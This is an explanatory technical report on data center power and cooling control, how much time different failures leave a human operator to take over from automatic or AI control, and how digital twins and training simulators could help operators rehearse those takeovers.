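# Simulators and digital twins for training data center operators to take over from automatic control

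## What operators would take over, and from what

A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. Software controls most of that plant from minute to minute. People supervise the software, maintain the equipment, and step in when either one fails. They get few chances to practice stepping in, because the plant serves customers around the clock and few managers will cause a failure on purpose. Two kinds of computer model offer a substitute. A digital twin is a model of one particular facility, which engineers match to its equipment and usually feed with its measurements. A training simulator is a model that a trainee operates through realistic controls while an instructor sets the conditions and inserts faults. Airlines and nuclear plants have used simulators for decades. Whether they would work as well in data centers depends partly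 on what operators would take over.

### Power and heat

Power arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down. It then passes through switchgear, which consists of cabinets of circuit breakers and the controls that open and close them. If the grid fails, those controls start backup generators and transfer the load to them. Generators need time to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a bank of batteries with power electronics, powers the computers in the meantime. Power distribution units (PDUs) take power from the UPS to the server racks and cooling devices (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI*).

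Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. In an older hall, air handlers blow cool air at the front of the servers and draw hot air away from the back. Racks built for AI produce too much heat for air alone, so a coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps liquid coolant through the servers and over the chips. OVHcloud's *Industrial Excellence meets Artificial Intelligence* lists pumps, plate heat exchangers, valves and sensors as components of the company's earlier CDUs. In the heat exchanger, the coolant warms a separate water circuit without mixing with it. The water carries the heat to a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) or directly to a dry cooler (an outdoor radiator with fans).

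Cooling arrangements vary. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes a sealed loop of water and glycol that the company expects to keep in use for up to a decade. It also describes a version for older buildings, with the pumps and heat exchangers in racks on the hall floor. The Johnson Controls (2026) reference design for one-gigawatt AI sites uses air handlers alongside CDUs, with chillers and dry coolers behind them.

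Pumps, fans and chillers run on electricity, so a power failure is also a cooling failure until the generators start supplying them. The ride-through time is how long computing can continue during that gap, and it limits what an operator can do.

### Four layers of control

The temperature of the water that leaves the chiller plant makes a convenient example, since every layer of control has some part in it.

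Hand operation is the lowest level of control. A person can run a pump from a switch on its own panel, turn a valve, or open and close a breaker.

One layer up are local controllers, each of which looks after a single quantity. Most use a method called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the desired one (the setpoint) to get an error *e*, and computes its output *u*, which might be the position of a valve, as

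*u* = *K*p·*e* + *K*i·∫*e* dt + *K*d·d*e*/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants, or gains. If the gains are too high, the valve overcorrects and the temperature swings around its target. Cao and colleagues point out that such a loop holds a temperature regardless of how much power that takes, and that most data centers still run at this reactive level.

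The building management system (BMS) coordinates the local controllers. It follows a sequence of operations, the written logic for how equipment should start, stop and respond. A typical rule might start a second chiller once the first has run near full load for ten minutes, or start the standby pump when the duty pump trips. The BMS also provides the screens operators use to see the plant.

Where a site has autonomous control, software above the local control system chooses and applies settings without a person approving each change. In the best-known account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system, which takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions, picks the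 combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and sends it to the site. The local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Phaidra (2026), which sells control software for data centers, says that ordinary PID control of liquid cooling lags by three to five minutes because the coolant has to warm up before a sensor detects the change. Its software instead monitors the racks' power draw and sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution unit (CDU) before the heat arrives. The company says this reduces the delay to under 10 seconds.

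In both designs the software adjusts the layers beneath it but leaves them in place, so they are still there when a person switches it off. Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators can leave AI control at any time, and that the plant then returns to the on-site rules and heuristics that were standard in the industry. The system also drops to a neutral state by itself if it violates a safety constraint, without an operator having to decide anything. The usual way out of AI control therefore leads to another automatic system, and operators don't have to work the valves by hand.

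That is only partly reassuring, because the BMS takes over the plant in whatever condition the optimizer left it, which may not be one the operators would have chosen. One Google operator told Gamble and Gao he was amazed when the AI learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. A fault in a shared sensor, a pump or the control network would also persist after control passed from the AI to the BMS. For faults like these, operators would have to go a step further and run the plant by hand.

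### What hand operation requires

Operators can take over switchgear from automatic control only if the equipment for manual operation is already in place. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are industrial computers, normally run the whole response to a grid failure. Russelectric's *Switchgear advantages* (2020), a brochure from a Siemens-owned manufacturer that sells to data centers and hospitals, describes circuits independent of the PLCs that let operators start generators, connect them in parallel and transfer the load even after a catastrophic PLC failure. The cabinets also have heavy-duty selector switches with their own wiring, and separate meters so that operators don't depend on the touchscreen for readings.

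Operators need skill as well as manual switches to bring generators online by hand. The first generator can connect to a dead bus (the common conductor, with no voltage on it) as soon as its own voltage and frequency are right. Each later generator has to match the voltage, frequency and phase of those already running, and closing its breaker at the wrong moment can damage the generator. To do this by hand, an operator adjusts the engine speed, watches an instrument that shows the phase difference, and closes the breaker as the phases align. The operator then has to add the load in steps that the running generators can carry. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) routinely do all of this, so an operator who has only watched them may well lack the skill to do it by hand.

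Not all equipment has such a bottom layer. A brochure describes only what one vendor sells, and other switchgear may offer less. Some cooling designs are removing local controls. OVHcloud says its newer CDU balances flow across the racks using only water pressure, flow and temperature, without any electrical communication. It says the CDU also runs the dry cooler, which therefore needs no control system of its own. This leaves fewer parts that can fail, but if the CDU's controller fails, the dry cooler presumably has no second controller to fall back on.

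### How far autonomous control has spread

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that Google's software at first made recommendations, which managers decided whether to apply, and that Google had since given it control of cooling at several sites. According to Gamble and Gao, the push for this change came partly from the operators, who found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

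Eight years later, most operators still use neither digital twins nor autonomous control, according to *Nvidia's vision* (Talib, 2026), a January note for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute. Talib classed the demonstrations that the chipmaker NVIDIA had publicized, at a research center in Virginia and for the large Stargate site in Texas, as pilots or validation environments.

The clearest case of production use came two months later, when Phaidra announced that it had tested its cooling agent on live clusters, including those of the cloud company CoreWeave, and that the two companies were extending it through CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. In its press release, Phaidra describes the agent as sending commands to working equipment and claims that it cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. Phaidra's other large deployment of the year leaves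 operators in control. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that the product going into Aligned Data Centers' sites is read-only, and that it looks for early signs of trouble and answers operators' questions.

Surveys suggest that advice is what most operators want. When Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked 613 of them what they would allow a properly trained AI to do, the answers were:

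| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Control equipment, such as cooling setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Make configuration changes to equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

These are statements about what people would permit, so actual use is probably lower. AI features are more widely available than used. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of vendors said their products had AI features, most commonly for cooling optimization and energy management, which tied. Such a feature may only draw a chart. Donnellan and colleagues add that the few organizations with experience of AI built for data centers tend not to share their results, so any estimate of how many sites run under autonomous control is rough. I think a handful of large companies use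 it in production, a larger group has pilots and advisory tools, and the majority still rely on the BMS, so that is what their operators would take over from.

### The five steps of a takeover

Suppose the heat exchanger in a CDU slowly clogs. The local controller opens the water valve a little further each day, which keeps the coolant at its setpoint. One night the valve reaches its limit, a large computing job starts, and the coolant begins to warm. An operator who takes over at this point has five things to do.

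1. Notice. The temperature display looked normal for weeks, and only the valve position gave the problem away. Noticing takes knowledge of how the plant normally behaves, including quantities that no alarm covers.
2. Diagnose. A clogged exchanger, a weak pump, a faulty sensor and over-warm water from the chiller plant can all show up as a high coolant reading. To tell them apart, the operator needs to understand how the parts affect each other and to know what state they are in tonight.
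3. Decide. The operator might leave AI control so that the BMS supplies colder water, start a standby unit, run the pump by hand, ask for less computing load, or call someone with more experience. The choice depends on how much time is left, what each option puts at risk, and who has the authority. It can reach well beyond the cooling plant. NVIDIA (2026), in a post about its Mission Control software, uses the coolant leak as its example of why compute, power and cooling need coordinated operation.
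4. Act. This calls for knowledge of the particular site: where the switch is, which valve has to open first, and which interlock will block the command.
5. Stabilize. The operator now does the work of the PID loop and has to judge how far to move the valve and how long to wait. He or she also has to recognize when the plant is steady enough to go back to automatic control.

The last step is easy to underrate, but if the temperature takes several minutes to respond, an operator who opens a valve, sees no change and opens it further will probably make the temperature swing.

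### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is still the usual starting point for explaining why people who supervise automation find these steps difficult. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions, which is the hardest. Meanwhile, automation has removed the everyday control work through which operators used to learn the plant.

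She cites earlier studies of process operators, which found that an experienced person moves a process to a new level with few actions and a smooth response, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Unlike a practiced operator, such a person may not know whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

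Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades under automatic control. People recall best what they use often, and they build a working understanding by trying things and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has not had that time and has to act on very little information. Later researchers called the resulting slowness the out-of-the-loop problem.

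She argues that people are also poorly suited to monitoring. Vigilance experiments had found that even motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as with the clogged exchanger, until it is too late to recover. If a computer does the job because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Google's optimizer, which chooses among billions of possible actions, fits that description closely. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence for supervisors without skill, who would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

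Bainbridge supported her argument with studies of process plants and flight decks, and not all of it applies to data centers. Operators have much less to do when a plant falls back from AI to BMS rules than when it falls back straight to manual control. Some AI tools may even teach operators new practices. Gamble and Gao report that Google's operators learned some from the recommendation system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, although they were still applying the recommendations themselves at the time. Bainbridge also allowed that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice from their ordinary work. Data center operators probably get some of this practice from routine maintenance, when they isolate pumps and transfer loads.

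Bainbridge says that a plant should shut itself down if shutdown is simple and inexpensive, and that the hard cases are processes somebody has to keep going, like an aircraft in flight. A data center falls somewhere between. Overheating chips slow themselves down for protection, and stopping the computers doesn't create the danger that stopping an aircraft in flight would. But outages can be expensive. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 71% of the 77 operators who gave a cost for a significant or worse outage put it at $100,000 or more, and 19% put it above $1 million. Companies therefore have good reason to want someone who can keep the plant running.

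I think the argument holds best for the rare case in which the BMS, its sensors or the PLCs have also failed. Better automation makes that case rarer, so operators get less practice at handling it. Bainbridge likewise concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Uptime has begun to raise a similar concern, and its *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls the loss of skill through AI tools an often-overlooked operational risk.

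Her first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is out of the question, she wrote, they need simulator practice.

### Design model, digital twin and training simulator

Data center companies already own a good deal of simulation software, but most of it is not for training operators. Engineers build a design model before construction to check, for example, whether a hall will stay cool with one air handler out of service. The model represents the building as drawn. Once the building opens, people move racks, replace pumps and change settings, and the model goes out of date unless somebody updates it.

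Talib contrasts static design files with a digital twin, a continuously updated model in which staff could test a change before making it or rehearse a failure without touching the live plant. Cao and colleagues arrange their twin in five tiers, which run from geometry through description, prediction and recommended settings to autonomous control, but none of the tiers provides for a trainee.

The word "training" can be confusing here because it sometimes refers to software. In the NVIDIA framework that Talib describes, developers train and test AI agents inside the twin before using them on real equipment. Unlike those agents, human operators need a screen that looks like the BMS and an instructor who can fail a pump without warning. But a simulator for training people can omit much of what a twin requires. Russelectric's switchgear simulator, for example, lets operators practise without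 operating the live gear, and it doesn't need live measurements. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator was enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, and that only training people in accurate, fast reactions required high fidelity, meaning a close match to the real plant in behavior, controls and timing.

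## How much time a failure leaves for a person

Each of the five steps of a takeover takes time, and the computers keep producing heat while the operator works through them. The heat load and the amount of material available to absorb it mostly determine how long the operator has, which ranges from seconds to days depending on the failure.

### Heat load and heat capacity

Suppose all cooling stops while the computers keep running. Their heat then warms whatever surrounds them. If *P* is the heat load in watts and *C* is the heat capacity of everything that warms up, in joules per kelvin (a kelvin is the same step as a degree Celsius), the temperature rises at the rate

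d*T*/d*t* = *P*/*C*

If the plant can still remove some heat *Q*, the temperature rises more slowly, at (*P* − *Q*)/*C*. If the equipment can warm by Δ*T* before it reaches its limit, the operator has *C*Δ*T*/(*P* − *Q*) in which to act. Almost everything an operator can do in a cooling emergency either lowers *P*, by cutting the computing load, or raises *Q*, by restoring some cooling. Sundaralingam, Joshi and colleagues, in *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure*, used an energy balance of this kind to estimate the average temperature rise after a chiller pump failed in a working data center.

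The hard part is deciding what to include in *C*. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a 2013 white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, modeled a hall 30 meters long, 24 wide and 4 high, with 100 racks producing 400 kW. The air in the hall weighs about 3.5 tonnes and needs about 3.5 megajoules to warm by one kelvin, so if it absorbed all the heat, it would warm by nearly 7 K a minute. But the racks weigh 545 kg each. If a kilogram of rack needs roughly 500 joules to warm by one kelvin, a fair guess for steel and electronics, the racks together have about eight times the heat capacity of the air. With both included, the hall would warm by only 0.8 K a minute.

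The true curve starts near the first figure and bends toward the second, because metal takes time to absorb heat from the air. Lin and colleagues explain that even a running server absorbs some heat, because warmer incoming air carries less heat away from the components and the chassis and motherboard absorb the rest. In a second, smaller room they modeled, the average air temperature rose 6.3°C in the first minute and only 2.6°C over the next four. A calculation that includes only the air is therefore about right for the first minute but predicts far too high a temperature by the tenth.

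A liquid-cooled chip produces hundreds of watts in a small piece of silicon and copper, and it depends on moving coolant to carry the heat away. When the flow stops, little heat can escape through the remaining path, which runs through the circuit board and into the air. The tonnes of metal in the hall then absorb little of the chip's heat, so the chip can overheat before a thermometer in the room shows any change.

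### Buying time with stored water

A tank of cold water adds heat capacity where the cooling system can use it. To absorb a load *P* for a time *t*, the tank needs a volume

*V* = *Pt*/(*ρc*Δ*T*)

where *ρ* is the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic meter), *c* its specific heat (about 4,190 joules per kilogram per kelvin) and Δ*T* the rise that the equipment can accept. Holding 10 MW for five minutes means absorbing 3 billion joules. With a 6 K rise, each cubic meter takes up about 25 million joules, so the site needs about 120 cubic meters, a cube of water roughly five meters on each side. That assumes the pumps keep running and that warm returning water doesn't mix with the cold water still in the tank.

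Denser racks need disproportionately more stored cooling water. Lin and colleagues calculated that their 400 kW hall would need 4.9 cubic meters to last through a 12-minute chiller restart. When they tripled the load without adding racks, the requirement rose to 26.5 cubic meters, more than five times as much, because the same metal absorbed a smaller share of the heat.

The formula also shows that saving energy can reduce the time available to act. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that each degree of warmer chilled water saves about 3.5% of chiller power, so software that minimizes energy use may run the plant warmer. If it leaves a margin of 4 K where operators used to have 6 K, the 120 cubic meters last three minutes and 20 seconds. The smaller margin may not set off an alarm, since every temperature is within its limit. An operator who learned the old figure would overestimate how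 long there was to act.

### The Binghamton experiments

The best public measurements of failed liquid cooling come from Binghamton University. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes tests on one rack of 14 servers. Liquid cooled only the processors, through cold plates, and fans cooled everything else. Two pumps in series circulated the coolant. The researchers switched off both pumps, recorded the chips' temperature, power and workload, and switched the pumps back on before the heat did any damage. They varied the computing load, the coolant temperature and the type of server.

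Their main measure was the time until the processor began to throttle, which means that it slows its own clock to produce less heat. For the servers with the most powerful processors, the times were:

| Processor load | Coolant at 45°C | Coolant at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 s | 34 s |
| 25% | 56 s | 82 s |
| Idle | 305 s | 353 s |

At full load, making the coolant 25 degrees colder added only 11 seconds. Reducing the load to a quarter added 33 seconds. The server model with the least powerful processors got through a 60-second failure at full load without throttling. Chips also leak more current as they get hotter, which produces more heat. In the warm-coolant test at full load, this leakage added 6% to the chip's power before throttling began.

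Alkharabsheh and colleagues concluded that such a failure can shut down a data center in less than a minute. They inferred the shutdown from the throttling they measured. A throttled server still runs, but they considered it too slow to be of practical use.

Losing one pump cut the flow by about a third and had no visible effect on the servers. In a separate test on a single server, a similar cut in flow raised the chip temperature from 61.1°C to 61.8°C. According to calculations, a rack with three times as many cold plates would also stay below the throttling point.

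### Newer chips

The most powerful processors in the Binghamton rack had a rated heat output of 160 watts. ASHRAE, the professional society that writes the industry's temperature guidelines, asks for tests at up to 1,000 watts in *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research bids due in December 2025. ASHRAE says no one had published data on how fast liquid temperatures may acceptably rise when cooling fails for high-density processors. Its own figure of about 30 seconds comes from servers of no more than 160 watts, apparently the Binghamton ones.

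The chip at Binghamton produced about 140 watts and took 23 seconds to warm by the 26 K that remained before throttling, so it behaved like an object with a heat capacity of about 125 joules per kelvin. As a rough extrapolation, such an object would warm by the same 26 K in a little over three seconds at 1,000 watts. Current cold plates are probably heavier, which would lengthen the time, but some chips run hotter or closer to their limits, which would shorten it.

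Companies that sell equipment for this problem give figures at least as alarming. Vertiv, which makes backup power supplies for cooling pumps, claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second, but publishes no measurement to support this. For a 1,000-watt chip with the Binghamton margin to heat up that fast, its heat would have to stay in the equivalent of about 100 grams of copper. That is conceivable while only the chip and its lid are absorbing heat, but less so once the cold plate begins to absorb it too. McGlocklin, in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, a July 2026 post from Schneider Electric, says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds, with little margin for an operator to intervene, but also gives no measurement.

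*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulated power failure in which the pumps had no batteries and there was no stored water. Temperatures passed ASHRAE's thresholds within seconds. Batteries for the pumps and fans delayed the rise, and stored water helped most. Wild's firm, the engineering consultancy Cundall, sells this kind of modeling. It compared its simulation of the storage tanks with a live power-loss test in October 2025, and the temperatures agreed to within 0.2°C. This supports the water side of the model well, but it doesn't check how fast a chip heats up.

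Hardware design can greatly change how much time a person has after liquid cooling fails. *Cooling Performance Testing of Attaway's Negative Pressure CDU* (Smith, Martinez and Irwin, 2020) describes a test of a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories whose processors have heat sinks with both water passages and metal fins. The supercomputer ran a demanding benchmark for eight minutes with its liquid cooling off. The server fans sped up from 7,000 to about 23,000 revolutions per minute, and some processors throttled, but the machine kept computing until the test ended. The test didn't establish how much longer it could have continued. Air cooling on this scale gets harder as chips grow more powerful, so the result shouldn't be applied to current AI racks.

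### Air-cooled rooms

In October 2023, Uptime Institute wrote that cooling failures "can be tolerated for minutes rather than seconds" in its slides for the *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) of ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency. The industry then cooled its computers mostly with air, and only 22% of 433 respondents in the same slides used any direct liquid cooling. The statement still fairly describes many older halls, but it is out of date as a general rule.

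ASHRAE likewise writes that air-cooled data centers typically allowed at least one minute without cooling, and often several. Measurements fit that range but vary widely. Panduit's *Benefits of Cold Aisle Containment During Cooling Failure* (2013) reports tests by a company that sells containment, the panels and doors that close off the aisle of cold air in front of the racks. Engineers ran eight cabinets of electric heaters and fans at 45.9 kW, switched off the cooling unit and waited for the hottest cabinet inlet to reach 35°C. This took four minutes with the aisle open and about 19 with it enclosed. With the aisle enclosed, the cabinet fans pulled air through the space under the floor and the idle cooling unit, whose cold metal and fluid absorbed some of the heat.

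That advantage may depend on where one measures the temperature. Alissa, Nemati and colleagues (2016), in *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, cut the cooling to a multi-aisle facility running real servers. With containment, sensors outside the servers showed more available time, as Panduit had found, but the servers' own data showed less, because the fans had to work against the resistance of the closed aisle. Tradat, Khalili and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Monitoring Methods in a Data Center Environment*, cite an earlier failure experiment in which external sensors overstated the available time by 70%.

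An operator watching only the room temperature could therefore think there were minutes left when the servers were already too hot. In the smaller room that Lin and colleagues simulated, the "cold" aisles also soon became hotter than the "hot" ones as the racks drew in their own exhaust.

Higher power density leaves less time in air-cooled rooms too. Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* compares two halls after 30 seconds without airflow. Temperatures stay within the allowable range at 50 watts per square foot, but inlet temperatures pass 100°F (38°C) at a higher density, such as 150 watts per square foot.

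### A grid failure from start to finish

Most of these processes occur together in a utility outage. The times below combine Panduit's figures for generators with Lin and colleagues' figures for a 400 kW hall that has batteries for the computers but not for the cooling.

| Time | What happens | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The grid fails. Batteries carry the computers, while fans, pumps and chillers stop. | Confirm that the generators are starting |
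| 10 to 60 s | Generators start, and switchgear transfers the load to them. Fans and pumps restart. | Start or connect a generator by hand if the controls fail |
| 1 to 12 min | Pumps circulate the cold water left in the pipes, and it gradually warms. Chillers run their restart checks. | Check each chiller, start a standby unit, ask for less computing |
| 12 min | The chiller begins to cool the water again. | Watch for a second trip |
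| About 17 min | Room air returns to its allowable range. | Decide when to restore normal settings |
| Later | Switchgear transfers the load back to the grid. | Be ready for another interruption |

Nearly all of these times vary by site. Panduit gives 10 to 20 seconds for a generator to come online, Lin and colleagues assume a minute, and Vertiv says 30 seconds is not enough. If no generator starts, the computers lose power when the batteries run out, no matter how cool the room is.

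Pumps can stop even without an outage. According to Vertiv, a voltage dip of 10% to 15% can trip the electronic drive that runs a pump, while the UPS keeps the computers running. Pump motors draw 1.2 to 1.5 times their normal current as they start, so a site may have to restart them in sequence to avoid overloading the supply.

The chiller usually takes longest to restart. Lin and colleagues write that its controls can tolerate a power interruption of only about 5 milliseconds. After a longer one, the chiller checks its control board, compressor, oil and water before it starts again. Restarting typically takes 10 to 15 minutes, or four to five on newer machines. In the modeled hall, the air warmed sharply in the first minute, cooled when the fans and pumps came back, and then climbed to about 41°C as the water in the pipes warmed. A five-minute restart would have limited the peak to about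 37°C. Backup power for the fans and pumps removed the first spike, and adding stored water and a fast chiller kept the room within its allowable temperature range throughout.

Engineers make all these choices before the outage. During the outage, the operator mainly has to find the one step in the automatic sequence that has failed and deal with it before the cold water runs out.

### Failures that leave seconds

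When all coolant flow to a fully loaded AI rack stops, no operator can notice, diagnose, decide and act in time. Google's cooling optimizer would also be too slow, because it runs on a five-minute cycle. Protection has to come from equipment that reacts by itself: a standby pump, a battery supply for the pumps, or the chip's own throttling. Alkharabsheh and colleagues also tried removing the computing load from a server after the flow had stopped, and the chip stayed at a safe temperature. They noted that the difficulty was moving the work quickly enough, so this too would have to be automatic.

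Training operators to take over during such a failure would be pointless because they could never do it in time, but they can practise for the condition that comes before it. A rack that has lost one of its two pumps may look healthy, as the Binghamton rack did, yet one more fault would leave only seconds to act. Before that second fault, the operator may have hours to start a spare unit, move work elsewhere or stop a maintenance job on the surviving pump.

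### Failures that leave minutes

A person who has several minutes can make a difference if they already know what to do. Typical failures that leave this much time are a chiller that fails to restart, a generator that doesn't connect, and the loss of the air handlers in a hall of ordinary density. People did not intervene in the first pump failure that Sundaralingam and colleagues recorded, but during the second they regulated conditions by hand, using several methods.

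Quick repair may not be enough. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* recounts how staff at the hosting company Hosting365 replaced blown fuses and restarted the chillers within 20 minutes, which was too late. The managing director later wrote that the suite could not tolerate even an 18-minute chiller failure. With no cooling, the heat balance implies that halving the computing load would have doubled the time available. Staff who know their margin is 15 minutes and the repair takes 20 should cut the load before looking for the fuse. ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* recommends settling such questions during design rather than doing the arithmetic five minutes before cutting power to a chiller.

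Partial failures tend to be less severe. Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis* describes a simulation in which some of a room's cooling units stopped and two kept running. Temperatures at four points in the aisles changed at first but soon settled at new values, although one hot aisle became much hotter. In such a failure, the operator has to judge whether the new temperatures are acceptable, and can do harm by reacting to the initial change.

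### Failures that leave hours or longer

Slow faults give the operator time but may give no clear alarm. McGlocklin's list of causes includes clogged filters, fouled heat exchangers, corrosion, failing sensors and degraded coolant. Automatic control can hide many of these, as it hid the clogged exchanger.

The controller and the operator often rely on the same sensors, so a faulty reading can mislead both. Tradat and colleagues compared two servers of the same model in one enclosed cold aisle. One reported an inlet temperature about 10°F (5.6°C) above that of the supply air, and the other about 2°F, though neither server was necessarily broken. If a sensor controlling the chilled water drifts until it reads 2 K too low, the controller keeps the reading at its setpoint while the water runs 2 K too warm. At a site counting on a 6 K margin, this removes a third of the ride-through time. Nobody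 finds out until the next power failure unless an operator compares the reading with a second sensor or asks why the chillers are using less power than usual.

A wrong setting can do the same damage faster. In October 2023, someone misconfigured the chilled-water system during an upgrade at an Equinix site in Singapore. The hall overheated and bank services went down, according to *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI control of air-cooled data centers. The paper's own results show how an optimizer can go wrong without any equipment failing. In a 40-day test with two changes to the operating requirements, controllers trained for one task let temperatures stray by up to 4°C beyond the agreed limits during retraining periods that lasted days. A supervisor then has plenty of time to switch to simpler control, but needs to recognize that the software's picture of the plant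 is out of date.

### What is worth rehearsing

Training should give priority to failures that leave only minutes to respond. They are rare, so few operators will have dealt with one, and hesitating uses up much of the available time. An exercise should run in real time, use the site's own restart times and heat load, and let trainees lose the room if they are too slow. It should also show them conflicting readings from the room and the servers, as a real failure is likely to do.

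Slow faults need a different exercise. Running three weeks of sensor drift in real time is impractical, so the instructor can start near the end, with the history on screen, or speed up the clock until the operator has to make a decision. The exercise should train operators to find the cause while all the main temperatures still look normal, and to decide whether to leave autonomous control before the fault makes it necessary.

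Operators also have to manage the recovery after an automatic shutdown, even when the original failure lasted only seconds. Wild reports that in Sydney, hot return water has made chillers difficult to restart. The hot water can raise the pressure in the evaporator, where the refrigerant boils, until the machine shuts down again a few minutes later. The return to grid power can bring another interruption of 100 milliseconds to a second, which is long enough to stop a chiller. When coolant reached the Binghamton servers again, their power use spiked because the chips went back to full work while the fans were still running fast. Lin and colleagues point out that a plant with no spare capacity cannot remove the heat that has built up, so the room stays hot even with every chiller running. Operators then have to hold back part of the computing load, perhaps while customers wait, until the water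 temperature is falling and the chillers have run long enough to show that they will stay on.

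## How a data center digital twin works

An operator who wants to practise restarting a chiller needs a model that reproduces what the plant and its controls do second by second. Engineers have built most data center digital twins for other purposes, such as deciding where a new rack should go or how warm the cooling water can be. A twin's purpose affects what its model includes, and therefore which failures it can reproduce.

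### From drawings to a display

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe each step in building a twin of a working data center's cooling system. The team, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, began with the layout of the racks, the enclosed cold aisles and the air handlers. They used manufacturers' specifications to model the pumps, fans, chillers and cooling towers, and simulated them together in EnergyPlus, a building energy program. They ran the simulation with many combinations of water temperature, air temperature and fan speed, and used the results to train a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of the simulation. Finally, they calibrated the twin against the site's historical measurements.

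Calibration is necessary because a manufacturer's curve describes a new pump on a test bench, while the installed pump may be worn or working against a dirty filter. If *y*ᵢ is a measurement, *x*ᵢ the conditions at that moment and *ŷ* the model's prediction, engineers look for the parameters *θ* that minimize

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*))²

A small total doesn't prove that every parameter is right. Heat capacity, for example, determines how fast the plant warms up after a failure, but records of steady running contain almost no information about it, because any value fits the data if the temperature hardly changes.

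Live measurements can then keep the twin in step with the plant. One common method, the Kalman filter, corrects each prediction by part of its error:

new estimate = prediction + *g*·(measurement − prediction)

For a single measured quantity, the gain *g* is close to 1 when the sensor is more reliable than the model and close to 0 when the model is more reliable. The Uptime Institute note *Digital twins* (O'Brien, 2025) points out that a mismatch between the virtual and the physical plant can reveal a hidden fault. A twin might expose a drifting temperature sensor this way, but if the gain is too high, the twin will drift along with the sensor.

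O'Brien lists the building management system (BMS) and other industrial controllers as sources of temperatures, power readings, settings and fault logs. Inventory software supplies the list of servers and cabinets. But O'Brien (2026) writes in *AI-accelerated digital twins* that the newest twins for AI sites still take their data from static files such as design drawings, and that operating data would help to validate these twins. Without operating data, such a twin is hard to distinguish from a design model.

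The results usually appear as graphs, tables or colors on a three-dimensional picture of the building. The picture can look equally convincing whether the numbers come from a detailed simulation or a rough estimate.

### Four kinds of model

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) gives the most detail. The software divides a room or a pipe into small cells and applies the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to each. For air with density *ρ*, velocity **v**, pressure *p* and viscosity *μ*, the momentum equation is

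*ρ*(∂**v**/∂*t* + **v**·∇**v**) = −∇*p* + *μ*∇²**v** + *ρ***g**

The left side describes how the air accelerates, and the right side gives the forces of pressure, friction and gravity. The solution can show hot exhaust flowing over the top of a rack and into the front of the next one, but it takes a long time to compute. O'Brien reports that a data center simulation by the software company Cadence took 8 hours and 15 minutes on conventional processors. A more advanced version took under 10 minutes on NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

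Surrogate models are much faster than CFD simulations. *AI-driven Thermal-aware Data Center Capacity Planning* (Li, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts the air temperature at cabinet inlets. It was trained on 1,000 CFD simulations of a 32-cabinet room with different server loads and fan speeds. A CFD run took about 25 minutes, while the network took 9 milliseconds. Generating the training data would take 17 days if the simulations ran one after another. In the evaluation cases, the average error was 0.23°C, but the largest was 12.11°C.

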